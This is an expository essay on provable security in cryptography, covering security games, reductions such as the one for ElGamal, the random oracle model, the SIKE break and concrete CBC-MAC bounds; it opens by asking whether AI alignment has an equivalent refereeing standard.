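# Security Proofs by Reduction and Game-Hopping as a Refereeing Standard in Cryptography, and Whether AI Alignment Has an Equivalent

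## Background: how a cryptography paper states a security claim

Cryptography is the design of methods for communicating and computing that stay secure while someone tries to defeat them, a definition close to that of the field's scholarly society, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Papers in the field propose such methods and claim they are secure. Since the early 1980s, readers have come to expect a particular kind of support for that claim, which cryptographers call provable security. The writer defines exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as success, describes the method, and proves that any successful attack on it would also solve another problem that experts believe to be infeasible. Rogaway, who helped bring this approach into everyday practice, estimated in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that about half of the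 papers at the field's top conferences took this form.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to show that they do. Alignment researchers publish methods for training and overseeing AI systems, along with claims about how the resulting systems will behave. As in cryptography, referees, who are fellow researchers, judge whether these papers merit publication. Is there a form of argument that all alignment referees would accept, as cryptography referees accept a definition followed by a proof?

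### Schemes, keys, primitives and adversaries

A scheme is the construction whose security a paper claims. The usual first example is symmetric encryption, in which two parties use a shared secret key to keep their messages private. In Bellare and Rogaway's course chapter *Symmetric Encryption*, such a scheme consists of three algorithms. The first generates the key, typically a random string of fixed length. The second takes the key and a message (the plaintext) and returns a ciphertext, which the sender transmits. The third takes the key and the ciphertext and returns the plaintext. So far, the only requirement is that decryption always recover the message, so an "encryption" algorithm that returned every message unchanged would qualify. Rogaway advises anyone who writes a definition to settle what kind of object a scheme is before asking how good a particular one is.

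Designers usually build a scheme from a primitive, a basic building block such as a block cipher. A block cipher takes a key and a block of fixed length, 128 bits in the case of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and returns another block of the same length. Under any one key, different inputs give different outputs, so anyone with the key can reverse the function. A block cipher alone is not a way to send messages. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, points out that primitives on their own solve no problem that anyone actually has, and he describes the cryptographer's job as turning them into schemes that do. These schemes need checking because a scheme can be insecure even when its primitive is sound.

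The adversary is any algorithm that tries to break the scheme. It does not have the key, but cryptographers assume that it can capture every ciphertext that passes between the two parties. They assume nothing about how it works, since the claim has to cover strategies that nobody has thought of. They do limit its resources, usually the running time, the number of queries it makes and the total length of the messages in those queries. Without such a limit, an adversary could try every key. The one-time pad withstands even an unlimited adversary, as Claude Shannon showed, but few users can manage its key, which must be as long as all the data the parties will ever encrypt with it.

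### From failed attacks to definition, scheme and proof

Before 1982, according to Rogaway, the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had tried and failed to break it. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (2016) describes a late example of this reasoning. While at IBM, Rogaway tried to find out what problem was solved by Kerberos, an MIT service that lets users and machines on a network establish who they are. Among the documents he found was a four-act play by Bill Bryant, in which a developer named Athena proposes a design, an attacker named Euripides breaks it, and Athena revises it. They repeat this until Euripides has no more objections, and the design stands. Rogaway had thought people were supposed to be ashamed of working this way.

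Failed attacks are evidence of security, but the strength of that evidence depends on who tried, for how long, and what they would have counted as a break. The older practice was weakest on the last point. For example, an expert who spends a year failing to recover the key has learned nothing about whether an eavesdropper can tell when the same message is sent twice.

The newer form dates from *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982), which defined what it means for encryption to keep a message private, gave a scheme, and proved that the scheme met the definition, assuming that a certain problem in number theory is hard. The standard paper has had a definition, a scheme and a proof ever since. Rogaway concedes that crediting one paper simplifies the history, because Blum and Micali, and separately Yao, did similar work on random-looking bits at almost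 the same time.

Bellare says "provable security" is in some ways a misleading name. He thinks the central step is probably the definition, which proves nothing, and the proof shows only that the scheme is secure if the primitive is. For that reason he sometimes prefers the term "reductionist security." Belief in the primitive still rests on the older kind of evidence. People trust AES because many of them have attacked it without success, and Bellare calls the design of good primitives more an art than a science. Because of the proof, attackers should spend their effort on a few primitives instead of on every scheme that uses them.

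Referees apply this standard, and for the field's main conferences they work under the IACR, a non-profit founded in 1983. It runs three general conferences (Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt), several specialised ones and a journal. At each conference, a program committee of researchers assesses submissions with help from outside reviewers, and IACR's *Call for Papers* for one specialised venue requires both groups to follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Crypto 2025 accepted 156 of 643 submissions, about one in four, according to the proceedings, *Advances in Cryptology* (2025). The load is growing, and in a slide presentation to members in *Crypto 2025*, the association's president, Abdalla (2025), put the load on a single merged review process for the three general conferences at more than 1,500 submissions a year.

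### The IND-CPA game

Bellare and Rogaway reject the obvious definitions of private encryption. Keeping the key secret is not enough, since the adversary might recover the message without it. Preventing the adversary from recovering the whole message is not enough either, since it might still learn part of the message. If an investor sends a broker one bit per stock, 1 for buy and 0 for sell, the first bit reveals what the investor will do with the first stock, and the sum of the bits reveals how many stocks the investor is buying. Privacy cannot be defined by listing everything that must not leak, because the list has no end. Requiring that the adversary have no idea what the message is asks for too much, because it may already know that the message is an English word or begins with a standard header.

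A security definition can let the adversary pick two messages and require only that it cannot tell which one the sender encrypted. Cryptographers call this indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA, and state it as a security game, an exactly specified interaction with a rule for when the adversary wins. The lecture slides *Symmetric encryption (1)* (2023) present a version in which the other player is a "challenger" who runs the scheme.

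1. The challenger generates a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The adversary sends messages of its choice, one after another, and receives an encryption of each.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, M₀ and M₁.
4. The challenger picks a bit b by a fair coin toss and returns an encryption of M_b.
5. The adversary may ask for further encryptions, and then outputs a bit b′. It wins if b′ = b.

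The two messages must have equal length because encryption does not normally hide a message's length. Steps 2 and 5 give the adversary an oracle, a procedure it can query but not inspect. Bellare and Rogaway use a slightly different version in which every query is a pair of messages, and one hidden bit, fixed at the start, determines whether the oracle encrypts the left or the right message each time. To get an ordinary encryption in this version, the adversary submits the same message twice. In a stronger game, IND-CCA, the adversary can also request decryptions.

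An adversary that ignores everything and guesses will win half the time, so the winning probability by itself is a poor measure. The advantage of an adversary A rescales it:

Adv(A) = 2 · Pr[b′ = b] − 1

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always guessing right gives 1. An adversary that guesses right three times in four has an advantage of one half. An adversary with a negative advantage can make it positive by reversing its answers. The probability is taken over all the randomness in the game: the coin toss, the choice of key, and any random choices that the encryption algorithm and the adversary make.

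There is a second way to write the same number. Since b is equally likely to be 0 or 1,

Pr[b′ = b] = ½ · Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 1] + ½ · (1 − Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 0])

and doubling this and subtracting 1 leaves

Adv(A) = Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 1] − Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 0].

Advantage is therefore also the difference in how often the adversary outputs 1 between the two messages the challenger might encrypt. If the adversary behaves the same way whichever message the challenger encrypts, it has learned nothing about which one it was. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if no adversary with practical resources gets a significant advantage. Cryptographers have defined "practical" and "significant" in more than one way.

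### What the definition rules out

The simplest way to encrypt a long message with a block cipher is electronic codebook mode (ECB), which cuts the message into blocks and encrypts each one separately under the same key. Bellare and Rogaway imagine a missile command centre that uses ECB and only ever sends one of two single-block messages, all ones for "fire" and all zeros for "don't fire". An eavesdropper who sees the first ciphertext cannot read it. But once a missile takes off, the eavesdropper can read every later order by checking whether its ciphertext equals the first, even though the key is still secret and the block cipher may be excellent.

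Like ECB, every deterministic scheme, meaning one in which the same key and message always give the same ciphertext, loses the IND-CPA game. The adversary picks two different messages X and Y of equal length and asks for an encryption of Y in step 2. In step 3 it submits M₀ = X and M₁ = Y. It outputs 1 if the ciphertext that comes back equals the one it already holds, and 0 otherwise. When b = 1, the challenger encrypts Y again, so the two ciphertexts are equal. When b = 0, the challenger encrypts X, and the ciphertexts must differ, because otherwise decryption could not return X in one case and Y in the other. The adversary is therefore always right, however long the key or strong the cipher. Its advantage is 1, the maximum, and it needs only two encryptions and a string comparison.

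Encryption therefore has to involve something that changes from one message to the next, either fresh random bits or a stored value such as a counter, and each plaintext must have many possible ciphertexts. This contradicts the older picture of encryption as a fixed table that pairs each message with one ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali had reached the same conclusion about the public-key schemes of their day, in which anyone can encrypt but only the owner of a private key can decrypt. Those schemes applied a trapdoor function, one that is easy to compute and hard to reverse without extra information, directly to the message. Anyone can see whether the resulting ciphertext is an even number, and so learns a fact about the message, namely whether it encrypts to an even number. No scheme of that kind can hide everything about a message, so Goldwasser and Micali's scheme used fresh random bits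 for each one. According to Rogaway, practitioners later accepted the need for randomness in public-key encryption with little comment.

Encryption needs something that changes from one message to the next, but that is not always sufficient. In cipher block chaining (CBC), the sender combines each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it, using XOR, a bit-by-bit operation in which equal bits give 0 and unequal bits give 1. The sender combines the first block with a starting value, which is sent with the ciphertext. Suppose the starting value is a counter, 0 for the first message, 1 for the second and so on. Repeated messages now produce different ciphertexts, but the adversary can predict the counter. It first asks for an encryption of the block that represents 0. The counter is 0, so the input to the cipher is 0. It then submits the blocks for 0 and 1 as its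 two messages, and the counter is now 1. If b = 0, the cipher's input is 0 XOR 1, which is 1. If b = 1, the input is 1 XOR 1, which is 0 again, so the cipher returns the same block as before. The adversary outputs 1 exactly when it sees that block repeated, and its advantage is again 1. An unpredictable random starting value defeats this attack. A reader with only a general sense that ciphertexts "shouldn't repeat" could easily have approved the counter version.

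Bellare and Rogaway present the claim that IND-CPA is the right definition of privacy as a thesis, not as something they have proved. They argue that a scheme that meets the definition also resists recovery of the key and of the message. They also show that it implies semantic security, a more intuitive notion from Goldwasser and Micali, and mention in passing that the two are equivalent. Semantic security requires that whatever an adversary can efficiently work out about a message from its ciphertext, it could have worked out just as easily without the ciphertext. Beyond such arguments, a community decides over time whether to accept a definition. Rogaway holds that a definition is best judged in retrospect, mainly by how many people use it and whether they find interesting things to say with it.

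One successful adversary is enough to show that a scheme fails the definition, and each of the adversaries above takes only a few lines to write down. Showing that a scheme meets the definition requires an argument that covers every algorithm within the resource limits, including those nobody has thought of yet, so no number of failed attacks can prove it.

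## Reduction to a hardness assumption

To cover every algorithm at once, cryptographers suppose that some adversary breaks the scheme, without assuming how. A reduction is an algorithm that runs this adversary as a subroutine and uses its answers to solve a problem that experts believe no feasible algorithm can solve. This belief is called the hardness assumption. If it is true, the adversary cannot exist.

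An algorithm S that can run an adversary is a reduction if, for every adversary A with advantage ε in the scheme's security game, S solves the problem with an advantage given by a stated formula in ε, and in not much more time than A needs. S chooses A's inputs and reads its outputs but never looks inside A. Writing such an S is hard for two reasons. A's success is only guaranteed inside the game, so S has to play the challenger's part exactly or almost exactly, usually without the secret key. S also has to embed its own problem in what it sends A, so that A's answer helps to solve it.

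The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong. Mohnblatt, in *Resources for Writing Security Proofs*, describes the aim as showing that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as breaking the assumption. An algorithm that instead uses a solver for the problem to break the scheme is an attack.

A reduction does not prove that a scheme is unbreakable, because it assumes that some problem is hard. Damgård points out in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* that nobody knows how to prove that any concrete problem is hard in the sense required. For public-key encryption, such a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is still an open question.

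Unlike a record of failed attacks, a reduction also rules out attacks that bypass the hard problem. Damgård's example is an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for encrypting with RSA, the best-known trapdoor function. Many people had tried and failed to invert RSA, but in 1998 Bleichenbacher broke the standard without inverting it, by sending altered ciphertexts and using what the decryption program's error messages revealed. If there had been a reduction from inverting RSA that covered such queries, his attack would also have been a method of inverting RSA. Without one, the failed attempts to invert RSA were no evidence that the standard could resist his attack.

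### From factoring to quadratic residuosity

In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed a public-key scheme that encrypts a message m as m² mod n, the remainder when m² is divided by n. The modulus n is the product of two large primes that only the receiver knows. Rabin proved that anyone who can take square roots mod n can factor n. His reduction picks a random number i and gives i² mod n to the root-finder. Each such square has four roots, and i is equally likely to be any of them, so half the time the root-finder returns a root j that is neither i nor −i. The greatest common divisor of i − j and n is then a prime factor of n. For n = 21 and i = 2, the square is 4, the root-finder may return 5, and 5 − 2 = 3 divides 21.

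*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) identifies a gap between this theorem and the security of the scheme, which arises because messages are not random numbers. Suppose an adversary can take roots only of squares of English sentences. It can decrypt any message written as an English sentence, but Rabin's reduction can't use it to factor. If the reduction squares a sentence, the adversary returns the same sentence, which doesn't help with factoring. If the reduction squares a random number, almost certainly none of the four roots is a sentence, so the adversary returns nothing useful. Factoring could therefore be hard even if the scheme failed for every message that people actually send.

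Their own scheme encrypts one bit at a time and relies on a different problem. A number is a quadratic residue mod n if it is the remainder when some square is divided by n. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of n can quickly decide whether a number is a residue. Anyone else can still compute the number's Jacobi symbol, which is +1 or −1. A symbol of −1 means that the number is not a residue. Exactly half the numbers with symbol +1 are residues, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell which without the factors. Gauss discussed the problem in 1801.

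The public key is n together with one non-residue y whose Jacobi symbol is +1. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod n. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends yx² mod n. With n = 21 and y = 5, the encryptions of 0 are 1, 4 and 16, and those of 1 are 5, 17 and 20. The receiver, who knows the factors of n, decrypts by checking whether each number is a residue. Each bit becomes a number as long as n, so with a 2,048-bit n, a one-kilobyte message grows to two megabytes.

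For a one-bit message the proof is almost immediate, because telling an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 is the same task as telling residues from non-residues. For longer messages, suppose an adversary can find two l-bit messages and tell their encryptions apart, outputting 1 more often for one than for the other by a margin ε. If we change the first message into the second one bit at a time, the adversary's rate of outputting 1 moves by ε over at most l steps, so at least one step moves it by ε/l or more. The reduction can find such a step by experiment, because anyone can encrypt with the public key. To decide whether a given number z is a residue, the reduction puts z in the position where the two messages on either side of that step differ, fills the other positions with fresh encryptions of the bits they share, and runs the adversary. The adversary's output is a guess about z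 that is slightly better than chance.

Goldwasser and Micali then turned this slight edge into near certainty. Their reduction multiplies z by many fresh random residues. Each product is a residue if and only if z is, and is otherwise random. The reduction runs the weak guesser on all the products and compares the rate of "residue" answers with the rate on residues it made itself by squaring. This works for every z, so for a given n the problem is either easy for all z or hard even on average. Encryption needs problems that are hard on typical inputs, and mathematicians' failure to solve the worst cases does not by itself show that typical cases are hard. There is no such result for the choice of n, so the assumption has to be that the problem is hard for nearly every n.

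### A reduction in full: ElGamal encryption

ElGamal's scheme of 1985 has a shorter proof. It works in a cyclic group G, a set of q elements that one can multiply and divide, in which every element is a power of one fixed element g. The receiver picks a random exponent x as the private key and publishes X = gˣ. To encrypt a message M, which must be an element of G, the sender picks a random exponent r and sends the pair

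(c₁, c₂) = (gʳ, M · Xʳ).

The receiver computes c₁ˣ, which equals Xʳ because both are gˣʳ, and divides c₂ by it.

The scheme relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, or DDH. A solver receives three elements U = gᵘ, V = gᵛ and Z, where u and v are random and secret. In a genuine triple, Z = gᵘᵛ. In a random triple, Z is a uniformly random element of G. The solver outputs 1 if it thinks the triple is genuine and 0 otherwise, and its advantage is

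Pr[S outputs 1 | genuine] − Pr[S outputs 1 | random].

Let A be any adversary with advantage ε in the IND-CPA game against ElGamal. ElGamal is a public-key scheme, so A can encrypt messages itself and the game needs no encryption oracle. The solver S works as follows.

1. S receives U, V and Z.
2. S gives U to A as the public key.
3. A returns two messages, M₀ and M₁.
4. S tosses a fair coin b and gives A the ciphertext (V, M_b · Z).
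5. A outputs b′. If b′ = b, S outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

Suppose the triple is genuine. Then U is a correct public key whose private key is u, and V is gʳ with r = v. The second part of the ciphertext is M_b · gᵘᵛ = M_b · Uᵛ, as in the scheme. A is therefore playing the real IND-CPA game. Since its advantage is 2 · Pr[b′ = b] − 1 = ε, it guesses b with probability ½ + ε/2, and S outputs 1 with that probability.

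Now suppose the triple is random. Multiplying a uniformly random element of G by any fixed element gives another uniformly random element, so M_b · Z has the same distribution whichever message S chose. What A sees is therefore independent of b, so A guesses right with probability exactly ½, whatever its strategy or computing power, and S outputs 1 with probability ½.

Subtracting,

Adv(S) = (½ + ε/2) − ½ = ε/2.

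S takes as long as A does, plus one coin toss and one multiplication. If ε = ½, S has a DDH advantage of ¼. If no feasible algorithm has a significant DDH advantage, then no feasible adversary has a significant advantage against ElGamal. The factor of 2 is a small loss, but in some other reductions the loss is large enough to affect the choice of key size.

S never learns u, the private key for the public key it handed out. It does not need u in the IND-CPA game, because A cannot request decryptions there. In the IND-CCA game A can request them, and S could not answer. ElGamal itself is insecure in that game, so a different proof would not help. Given the challenge ciphertext (c₁, c₂), the adversary requests the decryption of (c₁, g · c₂), which the rules allow because it is a different ciphertext. It receives g · M_b and divides by g to recover the message.

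The choice of group also matters, because the reduction is correct in every group but DDH is false in some. One example is the group of numbers from 1 to p − 1 under multiplication mod a large prime p. Goldwasser and Micali mention a fast test for quadratic residues mod a prime, and gˣ passes it exactly when x is even. The adversary chooses a residue as M₀ and a non-residue as M₁. From X and c₁ it learns whether x and r are even, and so whether Xʳ is a residue. Testing c₂ then reveals which message was encrypted, so the advantage is 1. Designers avoid the problem by using groups with a prime number of elements.

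### What a referee takes on trust

A referee who has checked every line of the ElGamal proof still has to accept DDH without proof. Damgård's test is whether the underlying problem is as simple, natural and well studied as possible. If it isn't, the proof may come close to assuming that the scheme is secure.

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor looked for a more exact test by asking how one would show that an assumption is false. Roughly, an assumption is falsifiable if someone can set random challenges and check the answers efficiently, so that anyone who could refute the assumption could do so by solving the challenges. DDH is falsifiable because a challenger can generate genuine and random triples, and a solver that keeps telling them apart has refuted it. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which dates from 1991, is not falsifiable in this sense. Under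 this assumption, any algorithm that receives g and h = gᵃ and outputs a pair (gʳ, hʳ) must "know" r, meaning that some companion algorithm, called an extractor, could extract r from it. Refuting this requires showing that some algorithm has no extractor, and there is no challenge whose answer would settle that.

Falsifiability is a weak test, though. "This scheme is IND-CPA secure" is falsifiable, since anyone can run the IND-CPA game as a challenge. A paper could therefore assume its own conclusion and still pass Naor's test. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who have criticised the field's use of proofs, complained in *The Brave New World of Bodacious Assumptions in Cryptography* (2010) about papers that rely on elaborate, little-studied new problems. In *Cryptographic Assumptions: A Position Paper* (2016), Goldwasser and Yael Kalai made a similar complaint from inside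 the field. They saw a sharp increase in assumptions that were hard to separate from the schemes that used them, and proposed that cryptographers rely on assumptions independent of the construction.

The strong Diffie–Hellman assumption is an example of what the critics had in mind. Dan Boneh and Xavier Boyen introduced it in 2004 to prove a signature scheme secure. The usual Diffie–Hellman problems give the attacker gˣ. The strong version also gives g raised to x², x³ and so on, up to a number of terms that grows with the number of signatures the attacker may see. In 2006 Jung Hee Cheon showed that if the attacker has d of these terms, and d divides the group order minus 1, finding x is faster by a factor of about √d. This did not break the assumption, but users who had chosen their group size based on the ordinary problem had less security than they thought.

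Cheon's result also supports the other side. Because Boneh and Boyen had stated their assumption as a problem about groups, a cryptanalyst could attack it without considering signatures and measure exactly how much the attack weakened it. The assumptions that now look standard were also new once. Some goals also seem to require unusual assumptions. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved in 2011, under a mild assumption, that no reduction of the usual kind can base the security of certain very short proofs of arbitrary computations on any falsifiable assumption.

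Even for ElGamal, the hardness assumption is only partly independent of the scheme. An adversary with a DDH solver can submit M₀ = 1 and a random element as M₁, then run the solver on the triple (X, c₁, c₂). The triple is genuine if b = 0 and random if b = 1, so the adversary has the same advantage as the solver. ElGamal is therefore IND-CPA secure exactly when DDH is hard, and logically the assumption restates the conclusion. DDH differs from an assumption invented for one proof because its statement mentions no ciphertexts, many unrelated schemes depend on it, and people have tried to break it for decades. A referee has to know this history of use and attack, because it does not appear in the proof.

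### The random oracle model

Many practical schemes use a cryptographic hash function, a public function such as SHA-256 that turns a string of any length into a short string that looks random. Often no one can find a reduction that relies only on standard properties of the hash function. In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway proposed analysing such schemes as if the hash function were a random oracle, a truly random function that every party, including the adversary, can evaluate only by querying it.

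This gives the reduction a lot of power, as in a variant of ElGamal where the ciphertext is (gʳ, H(Xʳ) XOR M) and H is the hash function. A solver receives U = gᵘ and V = gᵛ and must compute gᵘᵛ, which is at least as hard as deciding DDH. It gives A the public key U and the ciphertext (V, R), where R is a random string. It also plays the oracle, answering each new hash query with a fresh random string and keeping a list of the queries. Unless A queries the oracle at gᵘᵛ, R hides the message perfectly. An adversary with advantage ε must therefore make that query with probability at least ε. If A makes at most t queries, the solver can pick a query at random from its list and be right with probability at least ε/t.

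In the real world, an adversary that has the code of SHA-256 computes the hash privately, so the solver has no list of its queries. A proof in the random oracle model therefore covers only adversaries that treat the hash function as a black box.

Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that a scheme can be secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Their counterexample adds one step to a secure signature scheme. Before signing, the signer treats the message as a program, runs it on the message itself, and compares the result with the hash of the message. If the two match, the signer reveals the secret key. Nobody can write a short program that predicts a random oracle's output, so the signer almost never reveals the key and the scheme is secure. With any real hash function, an attacker can submit the function's own code as the message and get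 the key.

No sensible designer would add that instruction, and many cryptographers concluded that the model is safe for natural schemes. Damgård doubts this because of a 2002 result by Jesper Buus Nielsen. Nielsen's scheme encrypts a random r with an ordinary public-key method and sends H(r) XOR m alongside, much like the ElGamal variant above. The security goal is stronger than IND-CPA. An adversary who records all the traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the machines should learn only the messages sent to those machines. The proof needs fake ciphertexts that one can later open as any message. With a random oracle this is easy, because H(r) can still be set to any value until someone queries r. With a real function H(r) is fixed from the start, and Nielsen proved that no scheme in which the sender transmits a single message can meet the goal outside the model.

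The most widely used construction that relies on the random oracle model comes from a 1986 paper by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. It applies to proofs in which a prover convinces a verifier of a claim, such as that a program gives a certain output. The prover commits to its data in a first message, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers it. A prover that knew the challenge in advance could cheat. Fiat and Shamir replaced the verifier's challenge with a hash of the commitment. Anyone can then check the proof later without taking part, and blockchains use such proofs to protect large sums of money. If the hash function is a random oracle, it can replace an honest verifier, and suitable protocols can be proved secure.

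Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* explains how practice differs from the random oracle model. Modern proof systems handle almost any program, including programs that contain the hash function. A program that checks an earlier proof must contain it, because it has to recompute that proof's challenges. A random oracle has no short description, so no program in the model can include one, and the security theorem does not cover such programs.

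Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov exploited this in 2025 to attack a well-studied proof system based on a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, versions of which were in use. For any choice of hash function, they construct a program that computes the Fiat–Shamir challenge inside itself, and use it to produce an accepted proof of a false statement. They can also take any program and any desired output and build a second program that behaves identically on every input, along with an accepted proof that it gives that output. Testing only the second program's behaviour would not reveal the problem.

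Reactions differ on how much this matters in practice. The attacker has to choose the program, and Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the vulnerable cases "still highly contrived" but concludes that general proofs of security for Fiat–Shamir are now impossible. Fenzi (2026), in the preprint *How to prove more false statements*, has since extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, where a program controlled by the attacker generates the statement to be proved. As a repair, Fenzi proposes computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program, and gives a reduction showing that the repaired system is as sound as the underlying one without the generating step.

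### SIKE: a correct reduction and a false assumption

In July 2022 SIKE was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose encryption that would withstand quantum computers. SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key. Its designers had a reduction showing that, in the random oracle model, any adversary that won the IND-CCA game against SIKE would yield a solver for the problem behind SIDH, an older key-exchange protocol from 2011. That problem, which concerns maps between elliptic curves called isogenies, is to compute the shared secret from both parties' public keys.

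Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru told the SIKE team on 22 July that they could recover private keys, and posted their paper on 30 July, according to Communications of the ACM. Sutherland reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) that their code solved a challenge instance, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in under five minutes on a single processor core. The code broke the smallest parameters proposed for real use in less than an hour, and the largest in about 20 hours. David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, called the result "legitimate, and very impressive" in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), a thread on NIST's mailing list. NIST decided not to standardise SIKE, and Microsoft now warns readers not to use SIDH or SIKE (*Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE*).

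The reduction still turns any SIKE adversary into an SIDH solver, but an SIDH solver now exists, so the theorem no longer rules out attacks on SIKE. The break did not depend on an error in the reduction, so no referee could have caught the problem by checking the proof.

A referee could, however, have noticed that SIDH relied on a more specific assumption than the hardness of finding an isogeny between two given curves, a general problem reputed to be hard. For the two parties to reach the same secret, each has to publish where its secret map sends certain points. The assumption therefore had to be that the map stays hidden even when those points are known, a version of the problem that arose from the protocol's design. According to SoS-VO's *'Quantum-Safe' Crypto Hacked by 10-Year-Old PC*, attackers had tried for a long time to use the extra information and failed, until Castryck and Decru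 applied a 25-year-old theorem. Their attack does not solve the general isogeny problem, nor does it break CSIDH, another isogeny-based key exchange, which does not publish such points.

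## Concrete security bounds

The ElGamal proof did not put numbers on the adversary's "feasible" resources or its "significant" advantage. Choosing a key length requires those numbers, and for about ten years after 1982 most proofs did not give them.

### Proofs for large enough keys

Theoreticians treated a scheme as a family with one member for each key length k. An adversary counted as feasible if its running time grew no faster than some polynomial in k, and its advantage counted as negligible if it eventually shrank faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. Theorems stated in these terms are called asymptotic because they describe what happens as k grows without limit. Suppose an adversary has advantage 1 against every key of up to 1,000 bits and advantage 2⁻ᵏ against longer ones. Its advantage is negligible by this definition, even though a 1,000-bit key gives no protection against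 it.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the most popular block cipher of the time, has 56-bit keys and 64-bit blocks, with no longer versions for larger values of the security parameter k. Trying all 2⁵⁶ keys therefore takes a fixed number of steps, which any growing polynomial in k eventually exceeds, so the theory's definitions could not distinguish DES from a cipher with no security. Rogaway had understood as a graduate student that cryptographic theory did not deal with such ciphers, and that anything built from one would also lack a theoretical foundation. Theoreticians instead built their schemes from number-theoretic problems, and according to Bellare the results were usually far too slow for practice.

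Theoreticians could answer that anyone who wanted numbers could work them out from the proofs. Bellare accepts this but thinks this answer hid the importance of making reductions more efficient. Because few people had tried to improve them, many reductions were so inefficient that the resulting numbers were useless.

Bellare and Rogaway wanted a security proof for a method based on DES, and at first they too thought it was impossible. They solved the problem by recording each adversary's advantage together with the time and queries it needed, instead of classifying ciphers as secure or insecure. A theorem could then compare these numbers for the scheme with those for the cipher. An adversary can still try every DES key, but that takes up to 2⁵⁶ steps, so it does not affect a claim about adversaries that run for 2⁴⁰ steps. Cryptographers call this approach concrete security.

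### The CBC-MAC bound

Their test case was message authentication. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short string, also called a tag, that the sender computes from the message and a shared key so that the receiver can check where the message came from. CBC-MAC chains blocks as CBC encryption does, but it starts from zero and keeps only the last output. For a message with blocks M₁ to Mₘ and a block cipher E with key K, it computes

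y₀ = 0, yᵢ = E_K(yᵢ₋₁ XOR Mᵢ) for i = 1 to m,

and the tag is yₘ. Banks relied on the DES version, which was a US standard. As Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000), in *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, point out, nobody had ruled out that the method was completely insecure even with an excellent cipher. Designers who needed it simply assumed that it worked. Bellare and colleagues first presented their proof in 1994.

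The theorem connects two games. In the forgery game, an adversary B requests tags for q messages of its choice, then outputs a message and a tag. It wins if the message is new and the tag is correct, and Adv_mac(B) is the probability that it wins. In the cipher game, an adversary A queries an oracle that is either E_K for a random key K or a random permutation, which is drawn uniformly from all reversible functions on blocks of the cipher's block length. Adv_prp(A) is the difference between the probabilities that A outputs 1 in the two cases, and it measures the cipher's insecurity.

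Given any B, the reduction builds an A such that

Adv_mac(B) ≤ Adv_prp(A) + 2m²q²/2ⁿ.

Here n is the cipher's block length in bits, q is the number of messages whose tags B obtains, and m is the number of blocks in each message. A makes about mq queries and runs for slightly longer than B. The exact statement adds 1/2ⁿ, which is too small to matter, and requires mq to be at most about 2^(n/2).

Users have to estimate Adv_prp(A) from the known attacks on the cipher. The other term depends on no assumption, and Rogaway works out an example. Suppose B sees a billion messages of 1 KB each, and the cipher is AES. Then q is about 2³⁰. A block is 16 bytes, so m = 64 = 2⁶, and n = 128. The term is

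2 · 2¹² · 2⁶⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁷³/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵.

B's chance of forging a tag is therefore at most 2⁻⁵⁵ more than the insecurity of AES. With DES, where n = 64 and a kilobyte is 128 blocks, the added term for the same billion messages is 2⁷⁵/2⁶⁴ = 2¹¹. This is greater than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. To keep the term below one in a million, a DES user would have to change keys after about 23,000 such messages.

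The theorem also shows how to turn a forgery attack into an attack on AES. Bellare and colleagues imagine a scientist who finds a practical way to forge AES tags 1% of the time after seeing 2³⁰ messages of 16 KB each. The scientist would then also have a practical way to tell AES from a random permutation with an advantage of almost exactly 1%, which would be major news.

### Where the second term comes from

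The second term comes from collisions. The proof first replaces the cipher with a random function, which, unlike a permutation, can return the same output for two inputs. The mq outputs form about m²q²/2 pairs, and each pair coincides with probability 1/2ⁿ, so this replacement changes B's success probability by at most ½ · m²q²/2ⁿ. The tags are then fresh random strings unless two different chains feed the function the same input, which Bellare and colleagues show happens with probability at most 1.5 · m²q²/2ⁿ. The two amounts add up to 2m²q²/2ⁿ. When the tags are random strings, B can only guess, and the extra 1/2ⁿ is its chance of guessing right. Sums like this are typical of proofs by game hops, which change the game in small steps and bound the effect of each.

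Attackers can exploit the same collisions:

1. The attacker requests tags for q messages of m blocks. Their first blocks are all different, their second blocks are random, and all later blocks are zero.
2. If two of the tags are equal, the two chains must have met at the second block, because the cipher is reversible and the later blocks are the same.
3. The attacker XORs the same non-zero string into the second block of both messages. The chains still meet, so the two new messages also share a tag.
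4. The attacker requests the tag of one new message and submits it as the tag of the other.

For q up to about 2^(n/2), this attack succeeds with probability at least 0.316 · q(q − 1)/2ⁿ, whatever the cipher. So no proof can remove the q² from the bound, though a better one might reduce the m². Bellare describes attacks and proofs as opposite sides of the same coin. Here both give a limit of about 2^(n/2) messages, which is about four billion for DES.

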